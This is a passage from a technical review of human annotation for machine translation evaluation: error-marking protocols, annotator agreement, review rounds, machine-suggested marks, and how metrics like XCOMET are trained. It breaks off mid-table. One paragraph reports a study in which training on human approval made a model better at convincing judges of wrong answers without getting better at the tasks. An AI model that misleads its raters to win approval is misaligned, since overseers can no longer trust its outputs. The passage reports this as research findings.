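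Freitag and colleagues concluded that a plain scale is good enough for a yearly contest but that developers comparing two similar systems need MQM. Their example doesn't show much of an advantage for MQM. It compares two Chinese-to-English systems, DiDi and Tencent, which are 0.04 apart on the plain scale and 0.29 apart under MQM, but the scales have different ranges. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap is about 29% on the plain scale and 35% under MQM.

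Skilled annotators using a simple scale may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of several language models is best. But a reward model learns from judgements of individual responses, and even two groups of professionals agreed only moderately when judging individual outputs.

### When automatic metrics beat human raters

Automatic metrics can outperform human raters if the raters are poor enough. Freitag and colleagues compared the automatic metrics entered at WMT 2020 with the MQM ranking of the machine systems. The metrics' average tau was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English, although the second figure was not statistically significant on average. The WMT raters' tau was about 0.33 and 0.29, based on the published rankings of the same systems.

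The metrics did well only at ranking machine systems against each other. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations, the average tau fell to 0.12 and 0.16, because the metrics did not score those translations as better. Replacing the WMT raters with a metric would have given a better ranking of the machine systems but still missed the gap between machine and human translations.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked human annotators and newer metrics by how well each agreed with human judgements used as the standard. The best metrics often ranked level with the human annotators or higher. This is weaker evidence for the metrics than it seems, because an annotator can score lower by being more careful than the people who set the standard.

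### Does marking errors replace expertise?

Kocmi and colleagues' validation of ESA shows only that people competent in both languages can rank systems without MQM training, because the annotators were bilinguals and translators, not crowd workers. This is narrower than their claim that ESA gives the same quality as MQM without expensive MQM experts. Background seemed to matter even among these annotators, since the translators marked about twice as many errors as the bilinguals.

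Popov and colleagues reran ESA on English to Russian translations from WMT 2024 with in-house evaluators who had passed a test of advanced English but did not need a degree or any experience in translation. The study's professional translators used RATE, the researchers' own ten-category protocol.

| | WMT 2024 ESA | ESA rerun | Professionals, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
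| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Statistically distinct groups among eight translations | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The evaluators in the rerun marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators had, and almost as many major errors as the professionals, but their marks covered only 52% of the professionals' errors. The WMT marks covered 21%.

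Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter more than choosing the right protocol. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they never had the same people use both protocols. The rerun also differed from WMT in more than the evaluators' qualifications. Its guidelines included examples of major and minor errors specific to English and Russian, and its evaluators took more than four times as long. Some of the improvement may come from better instructions and more time.

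The newer *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of expertise. In this study, professional translators and assessors without translation training annotated the same 600 English-to-Russian translations. Both groups used RATE and had the same training materials, but the professionals also had to pass a selection test and an interview. Three professionals annotated every translation. The researchers used two of them as references and compared everyone else with each one separately.

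In the table, recall is the share of the errors marked by a standard professional that the annotator also marked, and precision is the share of the annotator's marks that the professional also marked. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). Any overlap counts as a match. The last column shows how often the annotator's marks favoured the same one of two translations as the professional's marks.

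| Annotator | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall on serious errors | Same translation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third professional | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessor, two translations shown together | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Assessor, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7 | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotator, ESA | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6 | 26.6% | 42.7% |
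| Three language models, marks merged | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1 | 82.0% | 69.3% |

The assessors who saw two translations together came within three F1 points of the professional. Showing them the second translation raised their F1 by about five points, so the layout of the task mattered more to this score than translation training. The assessors found many of the same errors as the professional, but expertise made a larger difference in two areas. The professional was ahead by roughly ten points on serious errors and roughly seven on choosing between translations.

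Most of what the WMT annotators marked was right, but they marked so little that many pairs of translations probably tied. That would explain why they scored below 50% in the last column.

The best language-model evaluator, which merges the reports of three models, matched the professionals' marks better than another professional did, but it was worse than that professional at choosing the better translation. All of these figures use professional opinion as the standard of correctness, so part of the professional's advantage may come from conventions that translators share.

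Hiring professionals doesn't guarantee thorough annotation. Zouhar and colleagues used professional translators in both trials of contrastive ESA. When annotators saw one translation at a time under the same new guidelines, the first group marked 3.5 errors per segment and the second marked 1.9. The selection of translation systems also differed, so the difference in annotators may not explain the whole gap. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that even expert annotators' ratings improved when someone went over the annotations a second time.

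### Could more cheap annotators do the job?

*Beyond Prompts* estimates that one professional pass over 10,000 segments costs about $48,920 and one assessor pass costs $6,500. A developer could therefore hire seven assessors per segment for the price of one professional. This would work well if assessors missed errors at random, because one would often catch what another missed.

Popov and colleagues tried a small version of this in their ESA rerun, where three evaluators instead of one annotated every segment. The scores became more stable and the ranking moved slightly closer to the professionals'. But the number of distinct groups stayed at six, and the human translation stayed in third place, while the professionals had ranked it first. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring, since RATE scores fluency separately and ESA's labels emphasise meaning.

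Another way to economise is to use experts for a small amount of data that has a large influence. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 examples of annotated translations in its prompt and measured how well it found errors. Its F1 fell from 39.3 without examples to 37.0 with examples from WMT annotations, even though experts had converted those annotations to the RATE format. The researchers then used examples that several professionals had annotated together, discussing disagreements until they reached a consensus. Two of these, chosen to cover most kinds and severities of error, raised F1 to 44.8.

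### Preference annotators for language models

People who compare language-model responses can also be tempted to reward what is easy to see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors. They also had models write more or less assertively, and annotators perceived fewer factual errors when the text sounded confident. A reward model trained on such judgements can learn to score text higher just for sounding confident.

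*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training a model on human approval. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

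These studies are a few years old and models have changed a great deal since, but training can still amplify annotators' systematic mistakes. This may make translations more literal and open-ended answers more confident in tone.

Expert annotators also need enough time. The participants in the second study had only minutes per answer, and a specialist in a hurry can also miss a well-hidden mistake. In *Beyond Prompts*, the professionals took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the assessors 5, while WMT's annotators for the same language pair took about 68 seconds in 2025. A developer who hires doctors to compare medical answers but pays them for only one minute per answer may get little of their expertise.

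Being able to look things up also matters more for judging a language model's answers than for judging translations, since an annotator judging an answer about tax law may have to find the relevant source first.

### Expertise without a profession

People ask language models for many things that no profession is formally qualified to judge, such as a holiday itinerary, a summary of a long email thread or advice about a quarrel between flatmates. The alternative is to define expertise by which errors a person can find.

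This is close to how Popov and colleagues chose their professionals. They preferred candidates with a degree in linguistics or translation but did not require one. Candidates had to correct a flawed translation, using the context and checking facts in the source. They then had to pass an interview. The MQM guidelines that Freitag and colleagues summarise similarly suggest testing annotators on texts with known errors.

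A developer could do the same for itineraries. Candidates might receive one that sends the traveller to a museum on the day it closes, allows too little time to change trains and leaves out a visa requirement. They would have to find the problems, correct them and say which would do the most harm. The mistakes should be as subtle as those in current models' answers. Otherwise candidates could pass by noticing only obvious errors, as annotators can with the damaged sentences in DA.

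Where there is no professional standard for the right answer, several strong candidates could annotate a few dozen responses independently and then settle their disagreements, as the translators did for the prompt examples. Their agreed annotations could serve as an answer key for screening other annotators. The person who made the request would still have to make some judgements, such as whether they would rather see two cities properly on a trip or five in a rush.

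A test of this kind covers only the errors its designers know about. If the designers and the candidates overlook the same kind of error, the designers won't plant it, and the test won't show that the candidates miss it.

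## Measuring and improving agreement between annotators

Ordinary annotation work has no answer key, unlike a screening test with planted errors, so researchers have two or more people annotate the same translations and measure how much they agree. Annotators who agree can still be wrong, but low agreement means that a different annotator would have produced noticeably different scores or marks, which matters a lot to anyone who plans to train a model on them.

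### Four kinds of agreement

Annotators can agree or disagree about four things:

- the ranking of whole systems
- the score of a single segment
- whether a particular passage contains an error
- exactly where the error begins and ends, and how severe it is

In the lozenge example, one annotator might highlight "at least" as a major error, while another highlights "at least two lozenges" as a minor one. They agree that the passage contains an error but disagree about its boundaries and severity, so their penalties differ by 4 points. Both may still rank the system below competing systems.

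Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement on scores. Like Cohen's kappa it corrects for chance, but it works with any number of annotators and can treat a small difference between two scores as less serious than a large one:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the scores that different annotators gave the same segment. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever segments they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. By convention, researchers want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

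Alpha can fall simply because translations are more alike in quality. Suppose two annotators give one translation 90 and 80, a second 70 and 70, and a third 50 and 60. The observed disagreement is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67, and the expected disagreement is 400, so alpha is 0.83. Now suppose all three translations are good, and the scores are 90 and 80, 80 and 80, and 80 and 90. The annotators differ by the same amounts as before, but alpha is −0.25 because the scores vary so little overall.

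Researchers mostly measure agreement on the marked spans with F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. The lenient version counts any overlap as a match, and stricter versions also require the same severity or the same boundaries. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* that ordinary alpha doesn't suit spans because annotators decide how many items there are and where each one starts, so there is no fixed list of items to compare. A "unitized" alpha exists for such data.

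F1 depends heavily on how closely two spans must match. In *LQM* (2026), which tests a variant of MQM, two people annotated each of 377 translations. Their F1 was 0.82 when any overlap counted as a match and 0.44 when the boundaries had to be identical. Where their spans overlapped, kappa for severity was only 0.43. The annotators usually found the same problems but often disagreed about their boundaries and severity.

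### How far professional annotators agree

The broadest recent evidence comes from Apple. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared human annotators with each other and with four language models. They used three collections of annotations:

- MQM annotations from WMT 2023 for English to German and Chinese to English, with three independent rounds
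- a private set of web texts in 70 language pairs, which professional annotators marked under MQM in two rounds
- ESA annotations from WMT 2025 for 14 language pairs

Most of these segments are long. The English ones from WMT 2023 average 144 words.

On the WMT 2023 data, agreement on scores was well below 0.667 for both language pairs. The table shows F1 for the marks. For major and minor errors, a match counts only if both annotators chose that severity.

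| What had to match | Two humans, WMT 2023 | Model and human, WMT 2023 | Two humans, 70 language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap between spans | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Segments without errors | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.18 |

The F1 of 0.10 for error-free segments is less alarming than it looks, because F1 doesn't correct for chance and is usually low for anything rare. If two annotators each left a random 10% of segments unmarked, their F1 would also be 0.10. In text of this length, marking one doubtful comma is enough to stop a segment from counting as error-free. On the WMT 2025 data, where annotators used ESA, the F1 was 0.47.

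Annotators also disagreed about error categories. Even for mistranslation, the most common category in the WMT 2023 data, F1 between human annotators was only 0.37. It was 0.19 for awkward style and 0.18 for grammar.

Agreement on scores was also low in the set of 70 language pairs. Few pairs met the 0.667 standard, but those that did included Russian to English and Chinese to English, in both simplified and traditional characters. Agreement was weakest for pairs that didn't involve English. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that some of those annotators lacked expertise or training, but they doubt that 0.667 is a realistic standard for such a subjective task.

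A very high alpha can be misleading too. For translation into Egyptian Arabic at WMT 2025, agreement between human annotators was above 0.90 for every type of text. But about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic rather than Egyptian, and annotators were told to give those a zero. Mixing so many zeros with ordinary scores made the expected disagreement very large, which raised alpha. The high alpha is therefore only weak evidence that the annotators agreed on subtler errors.

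The language models mostly gave those translations high scores despite receiving the same instruction, and their agreement with the humans was negative. Elsewhere the comparison was closer. Agreement between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the humans was significantly higher than agreement between the humans in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly lower in 7. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was significantly higher in 3 and significantly lower in 55. On the ESA scores, the humans usually agreed more with each other than with any of the models.

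Twenty of Gemini's 25 wins came from language pairs without English, where the humans agreed least, so its result is less impressive than it sounds. If one round of human annotation is careful and the other careless, a decent model will agree with the careful round much more than the two rounds agree with each other. Something like this probably happened in translation from English to Hindi and Thai, where the two human rounds agreed at about chance level or worse, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. A model can therefore help an organiser find a faulty batch of annotations, even if it isn't good enough to replace the annotators.

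None of the four models was among the strongest available by October 2026, and three of them ran with little or no reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

### Why rankings hold steady while marks disagree

Annotators who disagree about individual errors can still produce very similar system rankings. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 MQM segment ratings from professional translators. They compared how each pair of annotators ranked the systems (15 for English to German, 13 for English to Chinese), first within single documents and then over all the documents that both had rated.

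| Basis of the ranking | Tau, English to German | Tau, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

For Chinese, two annotators ranked roughly 65% of system pairs the same way based on one document, and over 92% based on all the documents. Agreement rose because much of the disagreement averaged out across documents, not because the individual judgements were better.

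In an invented example, two annotators give MQM penalties to systems A and B's translations of four segments. Lower penalties are better.

| Segment | Annotator 1, system A | Annotator 1, system B | Annotator 2, system A | Annotator 2, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 1.50 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 5.00 |

The annotators disagree about which translation is better on every segment, and the second is much stricter. Yet both averages put A ahead.

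Four segments would rarely be enough in practice. Suppose A is better by half a point on average, and the difference an annotator finds on one segment varies around that with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each annotator will then prefer A on 54% of segments, and two annotators with independent errors will agree on about half the segments, as they would by chance. But the average over 1,000 segments has a standard error of 5/√1000, or 0.16 points, so each annotator would almost certainly rank A first.

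For the WMT 2020 corpus, Freitag and colleagues gave the six annotators for each language pair similar amounts of work from every system, so the annotators' average penalties should have been about equal. The averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 for English to German, about 20% either side of the mean, and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese to English, about 30% either side.

Freitag and colleagues then drew smaller samples from the data to see how many ratings would reproduce the full ranking of ten translations with an expected tau of 0.9, which means about two of the 45 pairs are in a different order. They needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, where the machine systems were closer together relative to the size of their scores. Because the full ranking came from the same annotators, these numbers measure the work needed to make a ranking repeatable,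 which doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

One study found that, with 900 ratings available, it was better to rate three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than long stretches of a few.

### Giving every system the same annotators

In the invented example, suppose the organiser saves money by having annotator 2 rate only system A and annotator 1 rate only system B. A's penalty is then 3.75 and B's is 3.25, so B ranks higher even though it is the worse system, because its annotator was more lenient.

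The organiser can remedy this at no extra cost by assigning all the systems' translations of a document to the same person. Riley and colleagues tested this by simulating many evaluations from their data and counting how often every significant difference between systems in one evaluation had the same direction in a repeat. For English to German, using the same annotator across systems made this roughly twice as likely as unrestricted assignment did.

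Standardising each annotator's scores, as in direct assessment, also made rankings more stable. It helped most when the assignment was poor, and for English to Chinese it could fully make up for unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues also found that, on a fixed budget, rating each document once gave a more stable ranking than rating half as many documents twice.

These measures keep disagreement between annotators from distorting the ranking, but they don't reduce the disagreement. They also suit a contest better than a training set. If only one person annotates each response in a dataset, nobody can tell which of the marks a second person would also have made, so a developer would need to pay for repeat annotation of at least a sample.

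### Showing translations side by side

Annotators also contradict themselves. When two systems make the same mistake, an annotator who sees the translations at different times may mark it in one and miss it in the other. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators annotate pairs of translations using MQM, first one at a time and then side by side. In a third condition, they only chose the better translation or declared a tie. The same three people judged each translation in all three conditions.

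The researchers measured how consistently each annotator marked errors that appeared in both translations. They also used alpha to measure agreement between annotators on which translation their results favoured.

| Measure | One at a time | Side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same marks on shared errors, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Same marks on shared errors, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
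| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Annotators became far more consistent with themselves, but agreement between different people rose much less, especially for Chinese. Seeing both translations makes it easy to copy a mark from one to the other, whether or not another annotator would call it an error. Copying doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, though, because consistency also rose, to 46.9% and 63.5%, for systems that the annotators had never seen side by side.

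All the alphas are low partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Annotators who marked errors side by side agreed on the better translation somewhat more often than those who picked one without marking errors, though the difference was tiny for Chinese. Picking a translation without marking errors cost about a third less than ordinary MQM.

In trials of contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues found that showing annotators several translations at once modestly improved agreement on scores. Annotators who saw one translation at a time differed from each other by an average of 20.0 points out of 100, compared with 17.0 when they saw three at once and 19.0 with two or four. In a smaller trial with other annotators, clearer guidelines and a scale with fixed steps had reduced the difference from 15.9 to 13.4 without a side-by-side display. These changes may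 therefore help about as much as showing translations together.

### Having someone check the marks

Reviewing annotations a second time catches errors that the first pass missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, three professional translators independently annotated each news segment from the WMT 2023 data. One of them then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Some also reviewed marks from automatic systems. None of the translators knew where the marks they reviewed came from.

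| Origin of the marks | Kept unchanged | Deleted | New marks added, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81% and 83% | 11% and 10% | 30% and 41% |
| Another translator | 62% and 67% | 25% and 21% | 59% and 55% |
| An automatic system | 48% and 48% | 29% and 25% | 174% and 202% |

The first figure in each cell is for Chinese to English and the second for English to German. Even when reviewing their own annotations, experienced translators found roughly one new error for every three they had already marked, so many first-round disagreements must come from lapses of attention.

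To check whether the extra marks were an improvement, the researchers compared annotations from people who had not seen each other's work. After review, character-level F1 rose from about 0.31 to 0.37 for Chinese to English and from about 0.34 to 0.39 for English to German. Annotators also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal. That agreement rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese to English and from 57% to 65% for English to German. The improvement requires a second round of expert work and leaves most of the disagreement in place.

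Reviewers may also trust existing marks too much. To test this, the researchers added false major errors to one document per language pair, in places where none of the three translators had marked anything. Reviewers kept 12.8% of these unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few reviewers kept far more than the others, including one English to German reviewer who kept 78.8%.

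### Starting from machine suggestions

Having a model mark the errors first is cheaper. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark errors in the English-to-German texts from the first validation of ESA. Professional translators then corrected the marks and scored each segment themselves. The researchers measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores put the segments in exactly the same order.

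| | Ordinary ESA | With machine suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the annotators' own scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement on scores computed from the marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |

The main objection is that annotators may be agreeing with the machine rather than judging independently. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the way a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. Two annotators who accepted every suggestion would agree perfectly but contribute nothing. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the high agreement on marks to the suggestions. They put more weight on the agreement on scores, since the machine never proposed a score. But the annotators could see the marks when they chose their scores, and the average score fell by 5 points, so the suggestions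 may have influenced the scores too.

Other evidence suggests the annotators kept using their own judgment. They made as many corrections at the end of the job as at the beginning. In the test with planted nonsense words, which the machine's suggestions left unmarked, they marked the nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% in ordinary ESA. But they scored the damaged version below the intact one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% in ordinary ESA.

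The errors that the machine misses are a bigger worry. Annotators added no errors to 88% of the segments in which the machine had found none. Zouhar and colleagues inferred from this that the machine had missed little, and estimated that skipping such segments could save almost a quarter of the budget. But annotators would also add few errors if they were anchored to the machine's suggestions. The machine suggested 1.51 errors per segment and the annotators ended with 1.63, less than half as many as the original MQM annotators had marked. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, too, translators working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did.

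The best argument for machine suggestions is that annotators who saw them agreed more closely with people who had not. The assisted scores matched the original WMT annotations more closely than ordinary ESA scores did. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, translators who started from automatic marks generally agreed better with the reviewed, human-only annotations than those who started from nothing, and took 2% to 12% less time. The suggestions therefore helped on balance, although the translators in that study were MQM specialists who added about two marks for every one they were given.

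Less expert annotators may do worse. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the mistakes. Workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. They rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right value for each one they rejected, and a bonus for accuracy didn't help. People with a favourable view of AI missed more of the mistakes.

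Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement overstates quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions. A developer can guard against this by having some annotators work without suggestions, and by adding false marks to the suggestions and removing true ones. The suggestions should come from a different model than the one under evaluation. Zouhar and colleagues found that a GPT-4 translation system ranked first by both GPT-4's marks and those of the assisted annotators. They advise against using assisted annotations to test automatic metrics, because the data would be biased towards the metric that supplied the suggestions.

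### Agreement in preference data

Developers of language models usually report agreement as a plain percentage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that the annotators who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This percentage and an alpha of 0.24 measure different things, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean better agreement.

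Two annotators who choose each of two options equally often would agree half the time by chance. Correcting for this turns 73% agreement into a score of (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46. If both annotators instead preferred the newer of two models 85% of the time, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance, and 73% would be slightly worse than chance. An alpha of 0.24 on a choice between better, worse and equal corresponds to about 49% raw agreement if the three outcomes are equally common.

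Even the corrected figures aren't directly comparable, because Song and colleagues chose translation systems that were hard to separate, whereas a preference dataset may contain many pairs in which one answer is clearly bad. Comparing the two methods within their experiment is fairer, since the same people chose between translations and marked errors on the same texts. Agreement was slightly higher when they marked errors.

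### Noise or different standards?

A developer should average the annotations or pay for more careful work if disagreement is mostly noise, but if annotators hold different but reasonable standards, averaging produces a compromise that may match nobody's view.

Much of the disagreement between translation annotators seems to come from missed errors. When Popov and colleagues repeated ESA with slower, more thorough annotators, the new marks covered 88% of the WMT marks, while the WMT marks covered only 25% of the new ones. If the two groups had conflicting standards, each would have marked many things that the other didn't. Some imbalance would occur anyway, though, because people who mark more text will overlap with more of anyone else's marks.

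Annotators' agreement with themselves is harder to interpret. In the study of machine suggestions, some of the ordinary ESA annotators repeated their work two months later. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.222, lower than the correlation between different annotators, which suggests a lot of noise. In the main contrastive ESA trial, annotators who saw one translation at a time differed from their own earlier scores by 9.7 points and from each other's scores by 20.0, which suggests real differences between people. But they did the repeats within the same job and could look back at earlier screens, so some may have remembered their answers.

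There is also direct evidence that annotators apply different standards. In the Chinese to English data from WMT 2020, one annotator's average penalty for fluency errors was 1.13 and another's was 0.33. Riley and colleagues concluded from their own data that annotators differed mainly in harshness, with some marking as major what others marked as minor. The reviewers in *MQM Re-Annotation* deleted at least twice as many of a colleague's marks as of their own. Missed errors can't explain these deletions, because the reviewers could see the marks they were deleting.

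Annotators sometimes disagree because the guidelines don't settle a question. Thellmann and colleagues describe an English exam question that mentions "terrestrial plants" where it should say "planets". The German translation reproduces the error. An annotator who compares the two texts will find nothing wrong, while one who reads the German as an exam question will want to mark it. A sentence in the guidelines about whether to mark errors carried over from the source would resolve this.

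Other disagreements are matters of taste, which a guideline can settle only by favoring one preference over another. Kocmi and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which records what each person considers wrong, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one standard. They place free error marking closer to descriptive annotation and classification by a fixed list closer to prescriptive annotation.

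Language model researchers have drawn similar distinctions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes discarding logically inconsistent labels but keeping cases where annotators agree on which response is better and differ on how good each one is. Its reward model predicts a range of possible ratings instead of one number. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic judges to predict how opinions will divide. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that pooling judgements can hide answers that many people would accept. By contrast, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some annotators have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it.

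Mixing pairs that reflect opposite preferences can damage a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that models trained on such mixtures tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting, and that specifying what each comparison was about improved the results.

Marked errors make it easier to tell whether annotators disagree because one of them missed something or because they have different standards. If one annotator prefers answer A and another prefers B, a developer learns only that they disagree. If the first has also marked a false date in B and the second has marked A as too blunt, the developer can show each of them the other's marks. The second annotator will probably agree that the date is wrong and that they missed it. If the two still disagree about the tone, adding more annotators won't reveal a correct answer, so the developer has to decide whose standard the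 model should follow or let the standard depend on the user.

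## Training automatic metrics on marked errors

People can't judge every new version of a translation system, so researchers train automatic metrics to imitate human judgments. Some collapse marked errors into a score and train a model to predict it. Others train a model to label the wrong words, or have a language model write a list of errors. Researchers can also train metrics on pairs of translations instead of marked errors, as developers usually do with reward models.

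### Predicting the score

COMET, which researchers at the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020, established the usual design. It starts from XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, which converts the source, translation and reference into numerical representations. A small network on top turns these into one quality score. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared error:

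loss = (predicted score − human score)²

One of the 2020 versions of COMET learned to predict MQM scores. Another learned to rank translations from direct assessments (DA). COMET-22, a later version, predicts DA scores by regression.

Google's MetricX works in much the same way. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe a version built on Gemma 3, an open Google language model, with 12 billion parameters. It replaced MetricX-24, which used an older model of similar size. Training has two stages:

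1. The model learns to predict standardised DA scores from WMT 2015 to 2023. Most of the annotators were not experts, but the data cover nearly 50 language pairs.
2. It then learns from an equal mix of DA scores and MQM scores. The MQM data cover only a handful of language pairs. A label in the input specifies which kind of score to predict.

Both stages include a few artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because WMT data contain too few real ones.

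Regression discards the location, number and type of errors. For system A's lozenge sentence, the model would receive the text and a penalty of 7.1, but not the fact that "at least" accounts for 5 of those points. A sentence with one major error and a sentence with five minor ones have the same target. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, noted that most metrics trained on MQM data used only the final score.

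A model can recover some of this information by comparing many sentences. *XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that metrics trained only on DA scores rely on words that MQM annotators mark as errors.

Juraska and colleagues trained their metric on different combinations of data and tested each version on WMT 2024. The table shows roughly how often the metric ranked two translations, or two systems, in the same order as the human scores. The MQM columns are averages over three language pairs, and the ESA columns are averages over nine.

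| Training data | Segments, MQM | Systems, MQM | Segments, ESA | Systems, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 57.8% | 86.8% | 54.7% | 87.7% |
| MQM only | 60.0% | 84.7% | 54.2% | 86.5% |
| DA, then MQM | 60.8% | 85.9% | 55.0% | 85.7% |
| DA, then DA and MQM mixed | 61.1% | 85.8% | 55.1% | 87.1% |

Training on MQM instead of DA improved the ordering of individual translations by about two points, but only when the test scores also came from MQM. About two thirds of that gain came from English-to-German translations. The DA-only version was at least as good at ranking systems. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

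This is modest support for MQM scores, but it doesn't show that marking errors caused the gain. The MQM annotators were professionals and most of the DA annotators weren't, so professionals using a slider might have produced the same gain. Some of the gain may also come from the metric having learned habits particular to MQM annotators, which would explain why it disappears on the ESA data.

### Labelling the wrong words

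XCOMET, also from Unbabel, keeps the location and severity of each error. It has two versions, XL with 3.5 billion parameters and XXL with 10.7 billion, both built on larger versions of XLM-R. The input is the translation followed by the source, the reference or both. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a representation of each one. Two small networks then use these representations:

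- one predicts a quality score, normally between 0 and 1, from a marker at the start of the input that represents the whole text
- the other gives each token of the translation one of four labels: OK, minor, major or critical

Training combines the errors of both networks:

L = (1 − λ)(y − ŷ)² − λ(1/n) Σ αᵢ log pᵢ

Here y is the human score and ŷ the predicted one. The translation has n tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label of token i. The weight αᵢ is 0.08 when that label is OK and about 0.5 for each kind of error, because most tokens are correct and a model could otherwise do well by labelling nearly everything OK. A higher λ puts more emphasis on the labels and less on the score. The training procedure computes this loss for the source alone, the reference alone and both together, then adds the three results.

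There are three stages:

| Stage | Data | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 million DA scores, 36 language pairs | 0 |
| 2 | About 176,000 MQM examples, 14 language pairs | 0.983 |
| 3 | About 25,000 of the best MQM examples, each with three annotators | 0.055 |

The model learns to score translations in the first stage and to label errors in the second. The third stage restores any scoring ability that the second may have damaged. Critical errors are rare in real annotations, so Guerreiro and colleagues added artificial ones to the last two stages. They replaced some translations with unrelated sentences and repeated short phrases in others, as in "the island the island the island".

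To score a new translation, XCOMET first averages the label probabilities from its three kinds of input and picks a label for each token. It then joins neighbouring error tokens into one span and gives the span the most severe label that any of its tokens has. The spans produce a penalty:

e = (minor errors) + 5 × (major errors) + 10 × (critical errors)

The score inferred from the spans is

s = (25 − e)/25

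or 0 if the penalty is 25 or more. The final score is a weighted average of s and the three directly predicted scores:

final score = (1/9) × source only + (1/3) × reference only + (1/3) × both + (2/9) × s

Take system A's lozenge sentence again, "Take at least two lozenges per day , and let they dissolve slow in the mouth." Suppose the averaged probabilities for the first few tokens are as follows (the numbers are invented):

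| Token | OK | Minor | Major | Critical | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | OK |
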